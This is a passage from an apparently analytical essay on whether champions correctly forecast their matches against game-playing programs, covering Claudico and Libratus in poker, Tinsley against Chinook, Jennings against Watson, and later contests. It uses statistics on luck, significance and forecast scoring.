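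After his first game against the newer version of AlphaGo, Ke said that the program had still played much like a human the year before, but now played like a god of Go.

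## Poker professionals before Claudico and Libratus

In January 2017, four months before Ke Jie's match, four poker professionals lost badly to Carnegie Mellon's program Libratus in a twenty-day contest. Two of them, Jason Les and Dong Kim, had been on the team that beat the university's previous program, Claudico, in 2015, just as Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue before losing to it in 1997.

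### The game and its luck

Both matches used heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em, in which a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips. Each player gets two private cards. Five shared cards then go face up on the table in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player wins the chips in the pot by having the better five-card hand at the end, or by betting until the opponent gives up. Both players must make a bet before seeing any cards. The larger of these bets, the big blind, was 100 chips, according to Crowe's *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI* (2015). Both sides started every hand with 20,000 chips, which had no cash value.

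Win rates are usually measured in milli-big-blinds, or thousandths of a big blind, per hand. With a big blind of 100 chips, a player who wins an average of 10 chips a hand is winning 100 milli-big-blinds per hand. That is a large edge, but losing a full stack of 20,000 chips in one hand cancels the average gain from 2,000 hands.

The organisers reduced the luck by dealing every hand twice. While one professional played the program in the casino, a partner in a separate room played it with the two sides' cards swapped, so the program and the humans were dealt equally good cards overall. Some luck remained, because the two games diverged as soon as the players bet differently.

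The 2017 result gives a rough idea of how much luck can affect a match. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm's paper in *Science*, reports that Libratus won by 147 milli-big-blinds per hand, with a P value of 0.0002. Equally strong sides would produce a margin this large about once in 5,000 matches. The margin was roughly 3.7 times the typical error due to luck, so that error was about 40 milli-big-blinds per hand over 120,000 hands. The error is larger in shorter matches, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of hands.

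| Hands played | Typical error, milli-big-blinds per hand | Typical error in chips | Chance that a side weaker by 100 milli-big-blinds per hand is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 438 | 44,000 | 41% |
| 6,000 (about a day in 2017) | 179 | 107,000 | 29% |
| 30,000 | 80 | 240,000 | 11% |
| 80,000 (the 2015 match) | 49 | 392,000 | 2% |
| 120,000 (the 2017 match) | 40 | 480,000 | Under 1% |

Lee Sedol knew after three games that he had misjudged AlphaGo. A poker team can be clearly outplayed and still be ahead after five full days, so its members have much less reason to change their minds about their opponent.

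### The 2015 match and the "statistical tie"

Claudico played 80,000 hands at a Pittsburgh casino between 24 April and 8 May 2015, 20,000 each against Les, Kim, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk, then the top-ranked player in the world. A week into the match, a press release by Walters and Watts (2015), *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"*, summarised the four's expectations by saying they "were confident that they would crush Claudico", but no surviving quote from the players is as confident. On the opening day, Polk told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that he hoped to "take this computer down" (*Who's got the upper hand?*, 2015). He knew that computers would win eventually, but he wanted to make them "go a few more rounds".

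The professionals won by 732,713 chips (Spice and Watts, 2015, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest*). Over 80,000 hands, that is 9.16 chips a hand, or about 92 milli-big-blinds. Li won 529,033 chips, Polk 213,671 and Kim 70,491, while Les lost 80,482.

Tuomas Sandholm, the computer scientist who led the project, called the match a draw because the lead was not statistically significant. Polk disagreed, telling the Los Angeles Times' *Great Read* (2015) that the researchers would not have had the same attitude "if the shoe was on the other foot".

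The usual test of significance requires a lead of 1.96 times the typical error, or about 768,000 chips for a match of this length. If luck had the same effect in 2015 as in 2017, the professionals fell short by about 35,000 chips, less than two all-in pots. Sandholm was therefore right that they missed the threshold, and the match rules apparently provided for a draw in that case.

"Tie" is a poor description of the evidence, because if the two sides were equally strong, the humans would take a lead this large only about 3 per cent of the time. The result was compatible with anything from a tiny disadvantage for the humans to an advantage of nearly 190 milli-big-blinds per hand, with a best estimate of 92. Spice and Watts also compared the lead with the $170 million the players bet in total, which makes it look trivial. The lead should be compared with the effect of luck, and by that standard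 it was substantial.

Calling the result a tie also hides how much the professionals' win rate fell during the match. *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI* (Crowe, 2015) put their lead at 626,892 chips after 42,100 hands, or 149 milli-big-blinds per hand. The threshold at that point was about 557,000 chips, so they would have passed the test if the match had ended there. After that, they won just 28 milli-big-blinds per hand. Sandholm had said that both sides were improving during the match, and Claudico may have improved more, but a slowdown of this size could easily be luck.

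### What the four said before Libratus

Only Les seems to have left a record of what he expected before the 2017 match. He said in *Upping the Ante*, Spice's announcement of 4 January, that he had found Claudico tough and assumed the new program would be "even more challenging". He called the outcome hard to predict because the professionals had improved too. Most of them had started studying with publicly available game-theory software in the twenty months since the first match.

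On 11 January, the first day of play, Les said "I don't know what to expect" (Spice, 2017, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*). He compared Libratus to someone who had practised in Antarctica for years and was only now starting to play other people. The same day he told Motherboard, a technology news site, that there was "nothing to observe and study". He planned to exploit any weakness the team could "hopefully" find.

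Les did not predict the result of the match in these remarks, and he never said that his side was the favourite. He was much more cautious than Lee Sedol, who forecast 5–0 or 4–1.

The recorded remarks of the other three professionals, Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all date from after play had begun. Nine days into the match, Chou said that he and his colleagues had underestimated Libratus at first and had "high hopes" for the first couple of days (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*). In a remark published on 24 January, Kim said that he had not realised until that day how good the program was, and that it felt like playing someone who could see his cards. McAulay said after the match that Libratus had been tougher than he expected. All three were apparently surprised, but they spoke while losing or after they had lost, and their remarks don't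 show how confident they had been.

The bookmakers were more definite. Spice reported that international betting sites were offering odds of between 4 to 1 and 5 to 1 against Libratus. Those odds implied a chance of at most 17 to 20 per cent for Libratus and at least 80 per cent for the professionals, since bookmakers build in a profit. Poker players were among those betting, so the odds may partly reflect opinion within the profession, but they are not evidence of what the four players themselves thought. In the announcement of 4 January, a week before Spice reported the betting, the casino's general manager, Craig Clark, had suggested that the odds "may favor the computer".

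### What the first match could teach them

Both programs aimed at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. When two players alternate seats and one wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A human can therefore beat such a program in the long run only if the program departs from the equilibrium.

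Programs always departed from perfect play, because no computer could work through the whole game. Brown and Sandholm put the number of decision points at 10^161. Poker programmers therefore solved a simplified version, which grouped similar hands and allowed only certain bet sizes. Treating a $101 bet as $100 does little harm, but treating a $150 bet as $100 or $200 can produce a bad reply.

Professionals constantly consider how an opponent will interpret a bet, but Les learned in 2015 to see this as wasted effort against a program designed to play an equilibrium strategy. He told Motherboard that he had been too slow to drop the habit last time and would now concentrate on exploiting weaknesses as hard as possible. This form of anti-computer play made as much sense against Libratus as it had against Claudico.

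Knowing Claudico's particular weaknesses was less useful. The professionals had noticed and exploited its obvious bluffs late in a hand. Sandholm and his doctoral student Noam Brown then wrote Libratus from scratch, using about 15 million core hours of computing, compared with two or three million for Claudico. During play, Libratus worked out a new, more detailed strategy for the later stages of a hand. Spice's announcement described this change and linked it to the bluffs, so the players could have guessed a week before the match that their best-known advantage was gone.

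The professionals had no way of knowing how much difference calculating during play would make. Brown and Sandholm had tested Libratus against Baby Tartanian8, their program that won the 2016 computer championship. With only its precomputed strategy, Libratus lost by 8 milli-big-blinds per hand, which was within the margin of error. When it also calculated during play, it won by 63. Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by only 12 and 24.

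The researchers also measured how much a perfect opponent could win in a version of poker small enough to analyse exactly. A program that rounded unfamiliar bets to a size it already had a reply for could lose 1,465 milli-big-blinds per hand, but one that calculated a new reply to each bet could lose only 119. Odd bet sizes, an obvious way to exploit earlier programs, were therefore much less useful against Libratus.

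These results came out in December 2017, eleven months after the match. Like Lee, Les had seen only an earlier version of his opponent, though Lee had a record of that version's games against a professional.

### Twenty days in Pittsburgh

Libratus led by about $74,000 in chips after the first day and by more than twice that after the second, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI system beating human poker players at 20-day tournament* (2017). The professionals then recovered, and after six days they trailed by less than $50,000. "We were feeling really confident!" Les recalled in *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017).

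Suppose the professionals began with the 80 per cent chance of being the stronger side that the betting odds implied, and that whichever side was stronger had an edge of 92 milli-big-blinds per hand. By Bayes' theorem, every 72,000 chips they fell behind should then have halved their odds of being the stronger side.

| Point in the match | Libratus's lead in chips | Chance that the professionals are stronger |
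|---|---|---|
| Before play | 0 | 80% |
| Day one | About 74,000 | 66% |
| Day two | About 150,000 | 49% |
| Day six | About 50,000 | 71% |
| Day nine | 459,154 | 5% |

After the recovery, the players had good reason to be more hopeful than on day two, but not more confident than before the match. Two equal sides could easily be this close after about 30,000 hands, but even a team losing an average of 92 milli-big-blinds per hand would do at least this well about one time in six. Three days later, the humans' position was close to hopeless. By the eighth day, bettors had already given up on them and were betting on which of them would lose the least.

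These calculations assume that Libratus played the same way throughout, but it changed during the match. The professionals shared notes every night on the weaknesses they had found. "But every time we find a weakness, it learns from us", Chou said, and the weakness was gone the next day.

He was right in effect. Brown and Sandholm explain that each night Libratus identified the bet sizes its opponents had used most in the first round of betting. It gave priority to those furthest from any size in its strategy, and usually worked out replies to three of them by morning. The new replies were meant to work against anyone, and Libratus wasn't modeling the habits of these four players. But by sharing a discovery and all using it the next day, the professionals probably made it a top priority for repair.

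Luck also made it hard to confirm a weakness from a day's results. Suppose, with invented figures, that a weakness comes up in one hand out of ten and is worth 500 milli-big-blinds each time. The team would meet it about 600 times in a day, but the typical error in its average winnings from those hands would be about 570 milli-big-blinds, more than the weakness is worth. The players could still recognise a bad reply by thinking it through, as they had with Claudico's bluffs, but a day's results could hardly confirm their judgment. In chess, Levy had exploited the same habit of the Northwestern program in two games more than a year apart.

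Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead on 30 January, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 14.7 chips a hand, which agrees with the 147 milli-big-blinds in the *Science* paper. Brown and Sandholm say that Libratus beat each of the four individually and report a statistical significance of 99.98 per cent. That figure assumes that the hands were independent and alike, although both sides changed their play during the match. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge this in a note, but the margin is large enough that a more careful calculation would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

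The program won an average of 93 milli-big-blinds per hand through day nine and 185 afterwards, which fits Chou's impression that it got better every day. But the difference is only slightly larger than its typical error, so the score adds little to what the developers' account already shows.

The humans beat Claudico by 92 milli-big-blinds per hand in 2015 and lost to Libratus by 147 in 2017, a swing of 239 with a typical error of about 63. Some of the swing came from the change of team. Li and Polk, the two biggest winners in 2015, didn't play in 2017. Kim and Les played in both matches. Together they almost broke even against Claudico, losing 9,991 chips in 40,000 hands, but lost about 966,000 in 60,000 hands against Libratus, or 161 milli-big-blinds per hand. Their swing was therefore closer to 160, though a comparison based on two players is less reliable.

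### Was confidence reasonable?

The professionals arguably had good reason to expect another win. They had beaten what its developers considered the strongest poker program in the world, by a margin that would seldom occur by luck. Their play had improved since then, and nobody outside Carnegie Mellon had been able to study Libratus.

However, the win was twenty months old, and the professionals were about to play a different program. They would still be ahead only if the programs had gained less than about 92 milli-big-blinds per hand on them since then. Les himself had said in May 2015 that the advances from Tartanian7, the program before Claudico, "in just eight months were huge". Spice and Watts added that at this pace a program might need only another year to become clearly better than the professionals. Michael Bowling, who led a rival group at the University of Alberta, told the Los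 Angeles Times that month that mastering the no-limit game was one to three years away, and Libratus arrived within that time.

In the week the match began, Bowling's group published a paper claiming that its program DeepStack had beaten professionals at the same game over 44,000 hands. Other researchers had not yet reviewed the paper, and Brown and Sandholm later objected that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in heads-up play. Still, the paper was another warning, because DeepStack was a second program, from a different university, that seemed to be reaching professional level.

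On this evidence, a forecast close to even odds was easier to defend than the bookmakers' 80 per cent. Chou's hopes may have been too high, if he held them before the first hand. Les was about right to refuse to name a favourite. He was the only member of the winning team to lose to Claudico in 2015, and after that match he told Card Player, a poker magazine, that "the future is pretty strong for poker bots".

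## Champions of checkers, quiz shows, video games and programming

The checkers champion Marion Tinsley was at least as confident as Lee Sedol when he defended his title against the program Chinook in London in August 1992, and he won. At the opening ceremony, the day before the first game, he said he was free of stress "because I feel I can't lose", according to *I Can't Lose* by Jonathan Schaeffer, the University of Alberta computer scientist who led the team that built Chinook.

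### Tinsley before the 1992 match

Tinsley was a 65-year-old mathematics professor who had dominated checkers since 1955. By different counts, he had lost only about five to seven serious games in more than forty years. In his previous title match, in 1989, he won ten games, drew twenty and lost none, according to *Can God beat the computer?* (Hartston, 1992), an interview published on the morning the London match began.

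In the interview, Tinsley said he did not expect the machine to win and that if it did, "it will shock a lot of people, including me". He said God had given him a logical mind, so he had a better programmer than Chinook did. Nobody could check that claim, and it would have supported the same prediction however strong the program was.

Tinsley also had better evidence, because he had already played eighteen games against earlier versions of Chinook, four at the 1990 national championship and fourteen in an exhibition match in Edmonton. He won one and drew the rest (Propp, *Chinook*). In the game he won, as soon as Schaeffer played the program's tenth move, Tinsley told him he would regret it. The program was searching about twenty moves ahead and rated its own position as better. Schaeffer estimated in *Marion Tinsley* (1996) that it would have needed to search sixty moves ahead to see that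 the move lost.

Tinsley knew much more about his opponent than Kasparov knew about his in 1997. According to Schaeffer's account of the London match, his team kept no secrets from Tinsley. They told him about their endgame databases, which listed the correct result of billions of positions with few pieces left, and about a new computer that let the program search up to two moves further. Tinsley asked whether this would make the program stronger. When Schaeffer said yes, Tinsley replied, "Good!"

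Chinook's recent results also gave reason to favour Tinsley. In July it had lost a match to Don Lafferty, whom Tinsley had beaten in a title match, and in the week before London it lost its first two matches at the US Open. Those defeats exposed a serious programming error. Once the team had fixed it, the program won five matches in a row and drew the last. Its summer results therefore partly reflected a fault that no longer existed.

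Schaeffer, who knew the program best, shared Tinsley's confidence. He predicted that Tinsley would win by four games to none or five to one, and privately feared a heavier defeat.

### How narrow the win was

Tinsley beat Chinook by four wins to two, with 33 draws. He had trailed by two wins to one after fourteen games. In Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992), he said that long games and jet lag had kept him from sleeping and left him exhausted in the first week.

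His own wins owed a good deal to faults in the program that had little to do with its general strength:

| Game | Winner | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Tinsley | Chinook followed a weak opening from a published book, then missed a draw |
| 8 | Chinook | Tinsley blamed "enormous fatigue" |
| 14 | Chinook | Tinsley had forgotten his own published analysis |
| 18 | Tinsley | The computer froze and Schaeffer's team forfeited |
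| 25 | Tinsley | Chinook's stored opening knowledge contained an error |
| 39 | Tinsley | Chinook's team, one win behind with two games left, took extra risks |

The explanations for the last two games come from slides by the University of Alberta team, who had an interest in making the defeat look unlucky. The slides describe game 39 as "pulling the goalie", the ice-hockey tactic of leaving the net empty to add an attacker. Tinsley had some bad luck too. In the seventh game he overlooked a move that he admitted the next morning would have won.

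Tinsley scored 20½ out of 39, or 0.526 per game, which corresponds to a lead of only 18 Elo points. He had scored 9½ in his eighteen earlier games, a lead of 19. But Elo ratings make a champion's advantage look small in a game with so many draws, because two extra wins are enough to decide a forty-game match even if they hardly change the average score.

The next table shows how likely Tinsley was to win the match at various rates of winning and losing games, again assuming the games are independent.

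| Average result over 40 games | Tinsley wins the match | Tie | Chinook wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wins to 1 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 wins to 2 | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| 3 wins to 2 | 59% | 17% | 25% |

The top row uses the less lopsided of Schaeffer's two forecasts. If that forecast was right, Tinsley was a very strong favourite, and "I can't lose" was only a slight exaggeration. The middle row uses the actual result, and the bottom row roughly removes the game Tinsley won because the computer froze. At the rates in those two rows, his chance of not winning was between one in four and two in five.

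So Tinsley predicted the winner correctly but was probably too sure of it. A test match played beforehand gave one reason for more doubt. Chinook's new version scored 53.5 per cent against the old one, equivalent to a gain of about 24 points. Schaeffer's team did not consider the result significant, and it may have been luck. But Tinsley's lead over the earlier versions was only about 19 points, so a small real improvement could have made the match even.

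If Tinsley had lost two more games, his "I can't lose" might now be as famous as Lee's prediction of 5–0. Tinsley was roughly right about who the favourite was, but he was also lucky that the program's worst failure happened while he was behind.

### The 1994 rematch

Four months after the London match, Sports Illustrated reported that Tinsley was looking forward to beating Chinook again. By the morning of the rematch in Boston, on 15 August 1994, he was more cautious. Propp, who watched the match, writes that both Tinsley and Schaeffer predicted a close contest.

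Tinsley's reasons were much more specific than in 1992. He worried that the program had all his published games in memory and that Schaeffer's team had prepared new opening traps. He also feared getting tired, since the machine could play on indefinitely in a level position. Even his religious confidence had weakened. He told Propp that in a dream the night before, God had said, "I love Jonathan too."

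These worries were sensible. Schaeffer had given a rival programmer, Martin Bryant, part of Chinook's endgame database in exchange for Bryant's large collection of openings. This repaired a known weakness, since faulty opening knowledge had contributed to at least two of Chinook's four losses in London. The team had also finished the database for positions with eight pieces, whereas in 1992 they had completed only about 40 per cent of the endings with four pieces on each side.

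Tinsley was 67 and would play up to four games a day, but the match rules gave him some protection against fatigue. Schaeffer had promised that his team would offer or accept a draw once a position looked drawn, even if the program still rated its own side slightly better. Tinsley presumably took this promise into account when he forecast a close match. Without it, he would have had good reason to expect a worse result.

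The first six games were all draws, though Chinook came close to winning the second. After those games, Tinsley told Deseret News, in *Champion vs. machine in checkers*, that no human could match the program's stored knowledge and that "It's like playing a library." According to the University of Alberta's *Chinook vs. Tinsley*, he resigned the match and his title on 18 August because of his health, and doctors diagnosed cancer the following week.

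Six draws fit a forecast of a close match but are very weak evidence for it. At the draw rate of the London match, two players would draw six games in a row about 37 per cent of the time, and nearly as often if one of them were somewhat stronger. Tinsley had also claimed that he would never lose a match to Chinook or anyone else while healthy. The rematch didn't refute that claim, because he was seriously ill.

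After winning his first match by two points, Tinsley revised his forecast in the right direction and expected the rematch to be harder. Kasparov beat Deep Blue by the same margin in 1996, in a much shorter match, and concluded that he had a few years left.

### Jennings and Watson

Ken Jennings had to judge a machine's strength at *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show that has no player ratings. Three contestants hear a clue and race to press a buzzer. The first to press it may answer, and a wrong answer costs money. Jennings had won a record 74 games in a row. In January 2011, he and Brad Rutter, who had won more money on the show than anyone else, played two games against Watson, a question-answering system from IBM.

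The show's producers first asked Jennings about such a match in about 2009. In a February 2013 talk, *Watson, Jeopardy and me, the obsolete know-it-all*, Jennings recalled being "pretty confident that I was going to win". He had taken some classes in artificial intelligence and worked as a programmer, and he knew of no computer that could handle the puns and double meanings in the clues.

He recalled this four years later, but he had said something similar much sooner. In *Ken Jennings on 'Jeopardy!'* (Heussner, 2011), he recalled being "skeptical" that IBM could build such a machine. Doubting that a project will succeed is weaker than expecting to win, so he may have later remembered being more confident than he was. Or he may have been more guarded in 2011, when the match had not yet been broadcast and he couldn't reveal the result.

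His reasoning in 2009 fairly described what computers could do at the time, but he would be playing a later machine. IBM had already been working on Watson for about two years and would work on it for more than another year before the match. Levy had made much the same mistake in 1973.

Unlike Levy, Jennings soon had a chart of the machine's progress, which plotted how many clues *Jeopardy!* winners answered against how often they were right. Black dots marked his own games. The line for IBM's Watson began far below the winners and moved closer with each version. Jennings recalled becoming "a little more worried" as it approached his dots. He also watched recordings of Watson playing strong contestants and saw it handle wordplay that he had thought was beyond computers.

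Shortly before the match, IBM's programmers explained to the two men how Watson worked. Jennings had expected a few shallow tricks. Newsday's *Ken Jennings on Watson, IBM* quotes an essay in which he wrote that the system instead picked out key words, looked for associations and checked them against the category and other context, which sounded uncomfortably like his own method. Lee Sedol had a similar briefing the day before his first game and also became less sure afterwards.

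### A joke the day before

Jennings and Rutter's only statements that certainly date from before the match come from a press conference on 13 January 2011. Someone had compared Jennings to John Henry, the labourer of American legend who beat a steam drill and died of the effort. Jennings preferred the hero of the *Terminator* films, and said, "We're gonna take this guy out!" Rutter joked that he had an escape route planned in case Watson's descendants came back from the future to kill him, according to eCampus News' *Computer 1, humans 0* (2011).

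Neither remark is much use as a forecast. Jennings was performing for reporters and had just lost a short practice round to the machine. His line would look like one more champion's boast if quoted without the joke around it. Rutter does not seem to have said what result he expected.

The contestants played on 14 January, but the programmes aired on 14–16 February. Jennings therefore already knew that he had lost when Heussner's interview appeared, just before the first broadcast. The interview looks like a preview, with a headline about whether man can beat machine.

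Jennings's early confidence was also a stronger claim than it sounds, because in a three-player game a contestant can be better than each opponent and still be more likely to lose than to win. On the strength scale that underlies Elo ratings, a player has a better than even chance of finishing first only if their strength exceeds their opponents' combined strength. Rutter had never lost to a human on the show, so Jennings could hardly have claimed to be stronger than Rutter and the computer combined. In 2009, when the producers mentioned only a computer, he was probably thinking of beating the machine rather than winning a three-way match.

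IBM had the figure he most needed, Watson's record in about fifty test games against past champions. Neither the company nor the show would reveal it, according to *'Jeopardy!' to pit humans against IBM machine* (Bauder, 2010), published a month before the match. TV Insider's *On 'Jeopardy!' 15 Years Ago, IBM's Supercomputer Watson Beat Ken Jennings* reports that Watson won about 65 per cent of its games against former champions during development.

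Watson won 65 per cent of its three-way games against former champions, which would make it about 3.7 times as strong as each of them if its two opponents were equal. If Jennings and Rutter were each twice as strong as those champions, Watson would have had a 48 per cent chance of winning and each man 26 per cent. For all three to have the same chance, the two men would have needed to be 3.7 times as strong as the former champions. The estimate is rough because Watson was improving and the money at stake varies from clue to clue. Still, anyone who knew the 65 per cent figure would probably have made Watson the favourite over either man.

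One of Watson's practice opponents may have made the opposite mistake. In McKinsey's *Changing the game*, a contestant who had won two episodes recalls getting the invitation in October 2009 and thinking, "I'm going to lose." The contestant then beat Watson. But a player who expected to lose and did would have had much less of a story to publish.

### The buzzer

The producers of *Jeopardy!* made Watson physically press a buzzer, as people do, because they wanted the game to be as fair as possible, an IBM spokeswoman said in *IBM computer taking on 'Jeopardy!' champs for $1M* (Fitzgerald, 2011). This removed the advantage of sending an electronic signal directly, but it did not slow Watson to a human's speed or make its timing less precise.

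In the practice round, Watson won $4,400, against $3,400 for Jennings and $1,200 for Rutter. Watson answered about half of the fifteen clues, and none of the three players made a mistake, according to CNNMoney's *IBM's Jeopardy supercomputer beats humans in practice bout* (2011). The scores therefore depended on who answered first and on which clues they answered.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each player knows 70 per cent of the answers and that Watson buzzes in first three times out of four when it and at least one human know the answer. Watson would then answer about 54 per cent of the clues and each human about 22 per cent. If all three were equally fast, each would answer about 32 per cent. A contestant who correctly expected to know as much as the machine could still badly misjudge the score.

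In 2009 Jennings argued that a computer could not understand the clues. There is no sign that he had considered whether it could press the button sooner than he could. His forecast might have been closer if the rules had given every player the same reaction time. After the match he said that humans, with their "goopy neurons", could not equal Watson's reflexes, though Watson also had to find the right answers in time to press the button.

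Watson led by more than $30,000 after the first of the two games and won easily. Jennings wrote in Slate that feeling like the underdog had made him start too aggressively and get some high-value clues wrong. If he is right, his low expectations made the defeat worse. Kasparov's trust in Deep Blue's calculation had hurt him in a similar way.

### Video games and programming contests

Speed matters even more in video games, where a machine can give more commands than a person and take in more of the screen. In December 2018 DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each at StarCraft II, a real-time war game. AlphaStar could take in all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera around it. In January 2019 Komincz won a game against a version that also had to control the camera.

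That win came against a different version of the program and under different rules, so it can't show how much the camera mattered. But it does show why a forecast should specify the rules. A player who expected to beat a machine that used the ordinary camera would not have been predicting the outcome of the December games.

OpenAI Five, a program that plays the five-a-side game Dota 2, lost to two professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Both contests limited the characters teams could choose, which made the game simpler than the one professionals normally play. The program went from losing to winning in eight months, a little longer than AlphaGo took to surpass Lee Sedol, so a team that judged it by the 2018 games could easily have been too confident.

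In July 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław "Psyho" Dębiak won a ten-hour contest at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, and OpenAI's entry came second. There was no practical way to compute a perfect solution to the problem, so the entrants had to find the best one they could. A forecast that the machine would beat most of the finalists would have been right, and so would a finalist who predicted that a human would win, even if they lost.

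In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the best League of Legends team in 2026. He tried to deal with the problem of speed in advance by limiting the model to seeing the screen through a camera and to reacting and clicking no faster than a person. T1, the South Korean world champions, answered that they were ready. That isn't a prediction about the match, since a team can be ready to play and still expect to lose.

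Whether these newer contests fit the pattern depends on how their results compare with what the players expected. For checkers and *Jeopardy!*, the players' statements make a direct comparison possible.

| Player | Date of the expectation | Prediction | Result | Stated before the match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marion Tinsley | 16 August 1992 | He could not lose | Won 4–2, with 33 draws | Yes, the day before |
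| Marion Tinsley | Late 1992 | Looked forward to beating Chinook again | Six draws in 1994, then withdrew ill | Yes |
| Marion Tinsley | August 1994 | A close match | Six draws, then withdrew ill | Yes, according to Propp |
| Two-time *Jeopardy!* winner | October 2009 | Would lose a practice game | Won | No, recalled afterwards |
| Ken Jennings | About 2009 | "Pretty confident" of winning | Lost to Watson | No, recalled in 2013 |
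| Ken Jennings | 13 January 2011 | Would "take this guy out", said as a joke | Lost to Watson | Yes, the day before |

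## Whether champions did worse than other forecasters

Lee Sedol expected to beat a machine and lost 4–1, but his loss alone doesn't show that champions systematically underestimated machines. Marion Tinsley also expected to win, and he did. Champions made a systematic error only if they predicted wins and then lost, even though the evidence available beforehand favored the machine. Other people must also have seen what the champions missed. If grandmasters, programmers and bettors all made the same mistake, we learn little from it about champions in particular.

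### Counting the predictions

Fourteen predictions in chess, shogi, Go, poker, checkers and *Jeopardy!* are definite enough to score, because in each one a player or team expected a particular result in a particular contest. Levy bet on dates, so the table uses the two matches that decided his bets. The table leaves out jokes, hopes and promises to fight hard, as well as Habu's "2015" and Kasparov's "never", which weren't about a particular match.

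| Player and contest | Expected | Result | On record before play? | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy v Chess 4.7, 1978 | Win | Won | Yes | Right |
| Levy v Cray Blitz, 1984 | Win | Won | Yes | Right |
| Levy v Deep Thought, 1989 | Loss | Lost | No | Right |
| Tinsley v Chinook, 1992 | Win | Won | Yes | Right |
| Tinsley v Chinook, 1994 | Close match | Unfinished | Yes | Undecided |
| Kasparov v Deep Blue, 1996 | Win | Won | No | Right |
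| Kasparov v Deep Blue, 1997 | Win | Lost | No | Wrong |
| Watanabe v Bonanza, 2007 | Win | Won | Unclear | Right |
| Two-time *Jeopardy!* winner v Watson, practice game | Loss | Won | No | Wrong |
| Jennings v Watson, 2011 | Win | Lost | No | Wrong |
| Four professionals v Claudico, 2015 | Win | Won | No | Right |
| Fan v AlphaGo, 2015 | Win | Lost | No | Wrong |
| Lee v AlphaGo, 2016 | Win | Lost | Yes | Wrong |
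| Lee v HanDol, first game, 2019 | Loss | Won | Yes | Wrong |

Seven of the fourteen forecasts were right and six were wrong. Ten were forecasts of a win, and six of those came true. In two of the six wrong forecasts, the player expected to lose but won.

Of the four failed forecasts of a win, only Lee's was certainly on record before play began. The evidence for the other three is what Kasparov, Jennings and Fan said after they had lost.

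Six wins out of ten would still be a poor record for very confident people. If each player had really had a 90 per cent chance of winning, the chance of four or more losing would have been only about 1 per cent. If each had had a 75 per cent chance, it would have been about 22 per cent. So the count fits players who were somewhat too sure of themselves, but only if these ten are a fair sample of the forecasts champions made, which they probably aren't.

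### Why the losses stand out

A champion who predicts every year that he will win is right until his last match, but people remember thatloss. In 1989 Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him. That October he won both games against Deep Thought. *Chess King Kasparov Beats Computer* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that he was "very happy" that he could do what he wanted in each game. He won again in 1996. IBM retired the machine after he lost in 1997, so the series ended with his only match defeat.

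A forecaster's Brier score can depend heavily on which matches we include. The score is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and what happened, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose a champion plays a machine once a year for five years and gives himself a 90 per cent chance each time. He wins the first four matches and loses the fifth. Each win adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the loss adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. His score is (4 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 5 = 0.17 over all five matches, but 0.81 if we include only the last.

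| Forecaster | Champion's chance in each of the five matches | Score for all five | Score for the last alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident champion | 90% every time | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Someone with no opinion | 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pessimist | 10% every time | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Someone who follows the machine's progress | 95%, 90%, 80%, 65%, 45% | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The pessimist was wrong four years in a row, but seems prescient to anyone who remembers only the fifth match. Over the whole run, the champion did far better than the pessimist and a little better than someone who always said 50 per cent. But he had more than twice the error of the forecaster in the bottom row, who lowered the estimate as the machine improved.

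Developers can also influence when a match takes place. Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, told the University of Toronto writer Haikara that internal tests had given the team "confidence in our chances" against Lee. If a company waits for such results before issuing a challenge, the champion's information will tend to be out of date. Schaeffer and Plaat note that IBM bought its match with Kasparov, whereas a human challenger would have had to qualify by beating other leading players, in games Kasparov could have studied.

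Developers did not always wait until they were ready. The Deep Thought team did not expect to beat Kasparov in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). In February 1990, soon after its main members had joined IBM, the team played a single game against Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, and again expected to lose. Feng-hsiung Hsu, the machine's designer, predicted that he would resign on its behalf between moves 40 and 60, in an endgame that Karpov was clearly winning. Müller and Schaeffer report that he resigned on move 65, but few people remember the game as one that a champion won as expected.

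Players who expect to lose can also decline to play. In *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a discussion on an internet chess group, one reader guessed that a program would beat the world champion in a single game in 1996 but never in a match, because no champion would agree to a match once the machines were obviously getting stronger. He was right about the game but not the match. Still, refusals can distort the record even if only some players refuse.

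Recorded forecasts can be too optimistic even when players as a group are not, because those who expect to lose may decline to play. Suppose five players each have an even chance against a machine. Two put their chance at 30 per cent, one at 50 and two at 70, so their average forecast is right. If only the two optimists agree to play, every recorded forecast is 20 percentage points too high. In shogi, the professionals' association restricted public games against programs, and Habu never played an official match against a leading one. Nobody knows how many pessimistic forecasts went unrecorded because no match took place.

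### What the evidence supported

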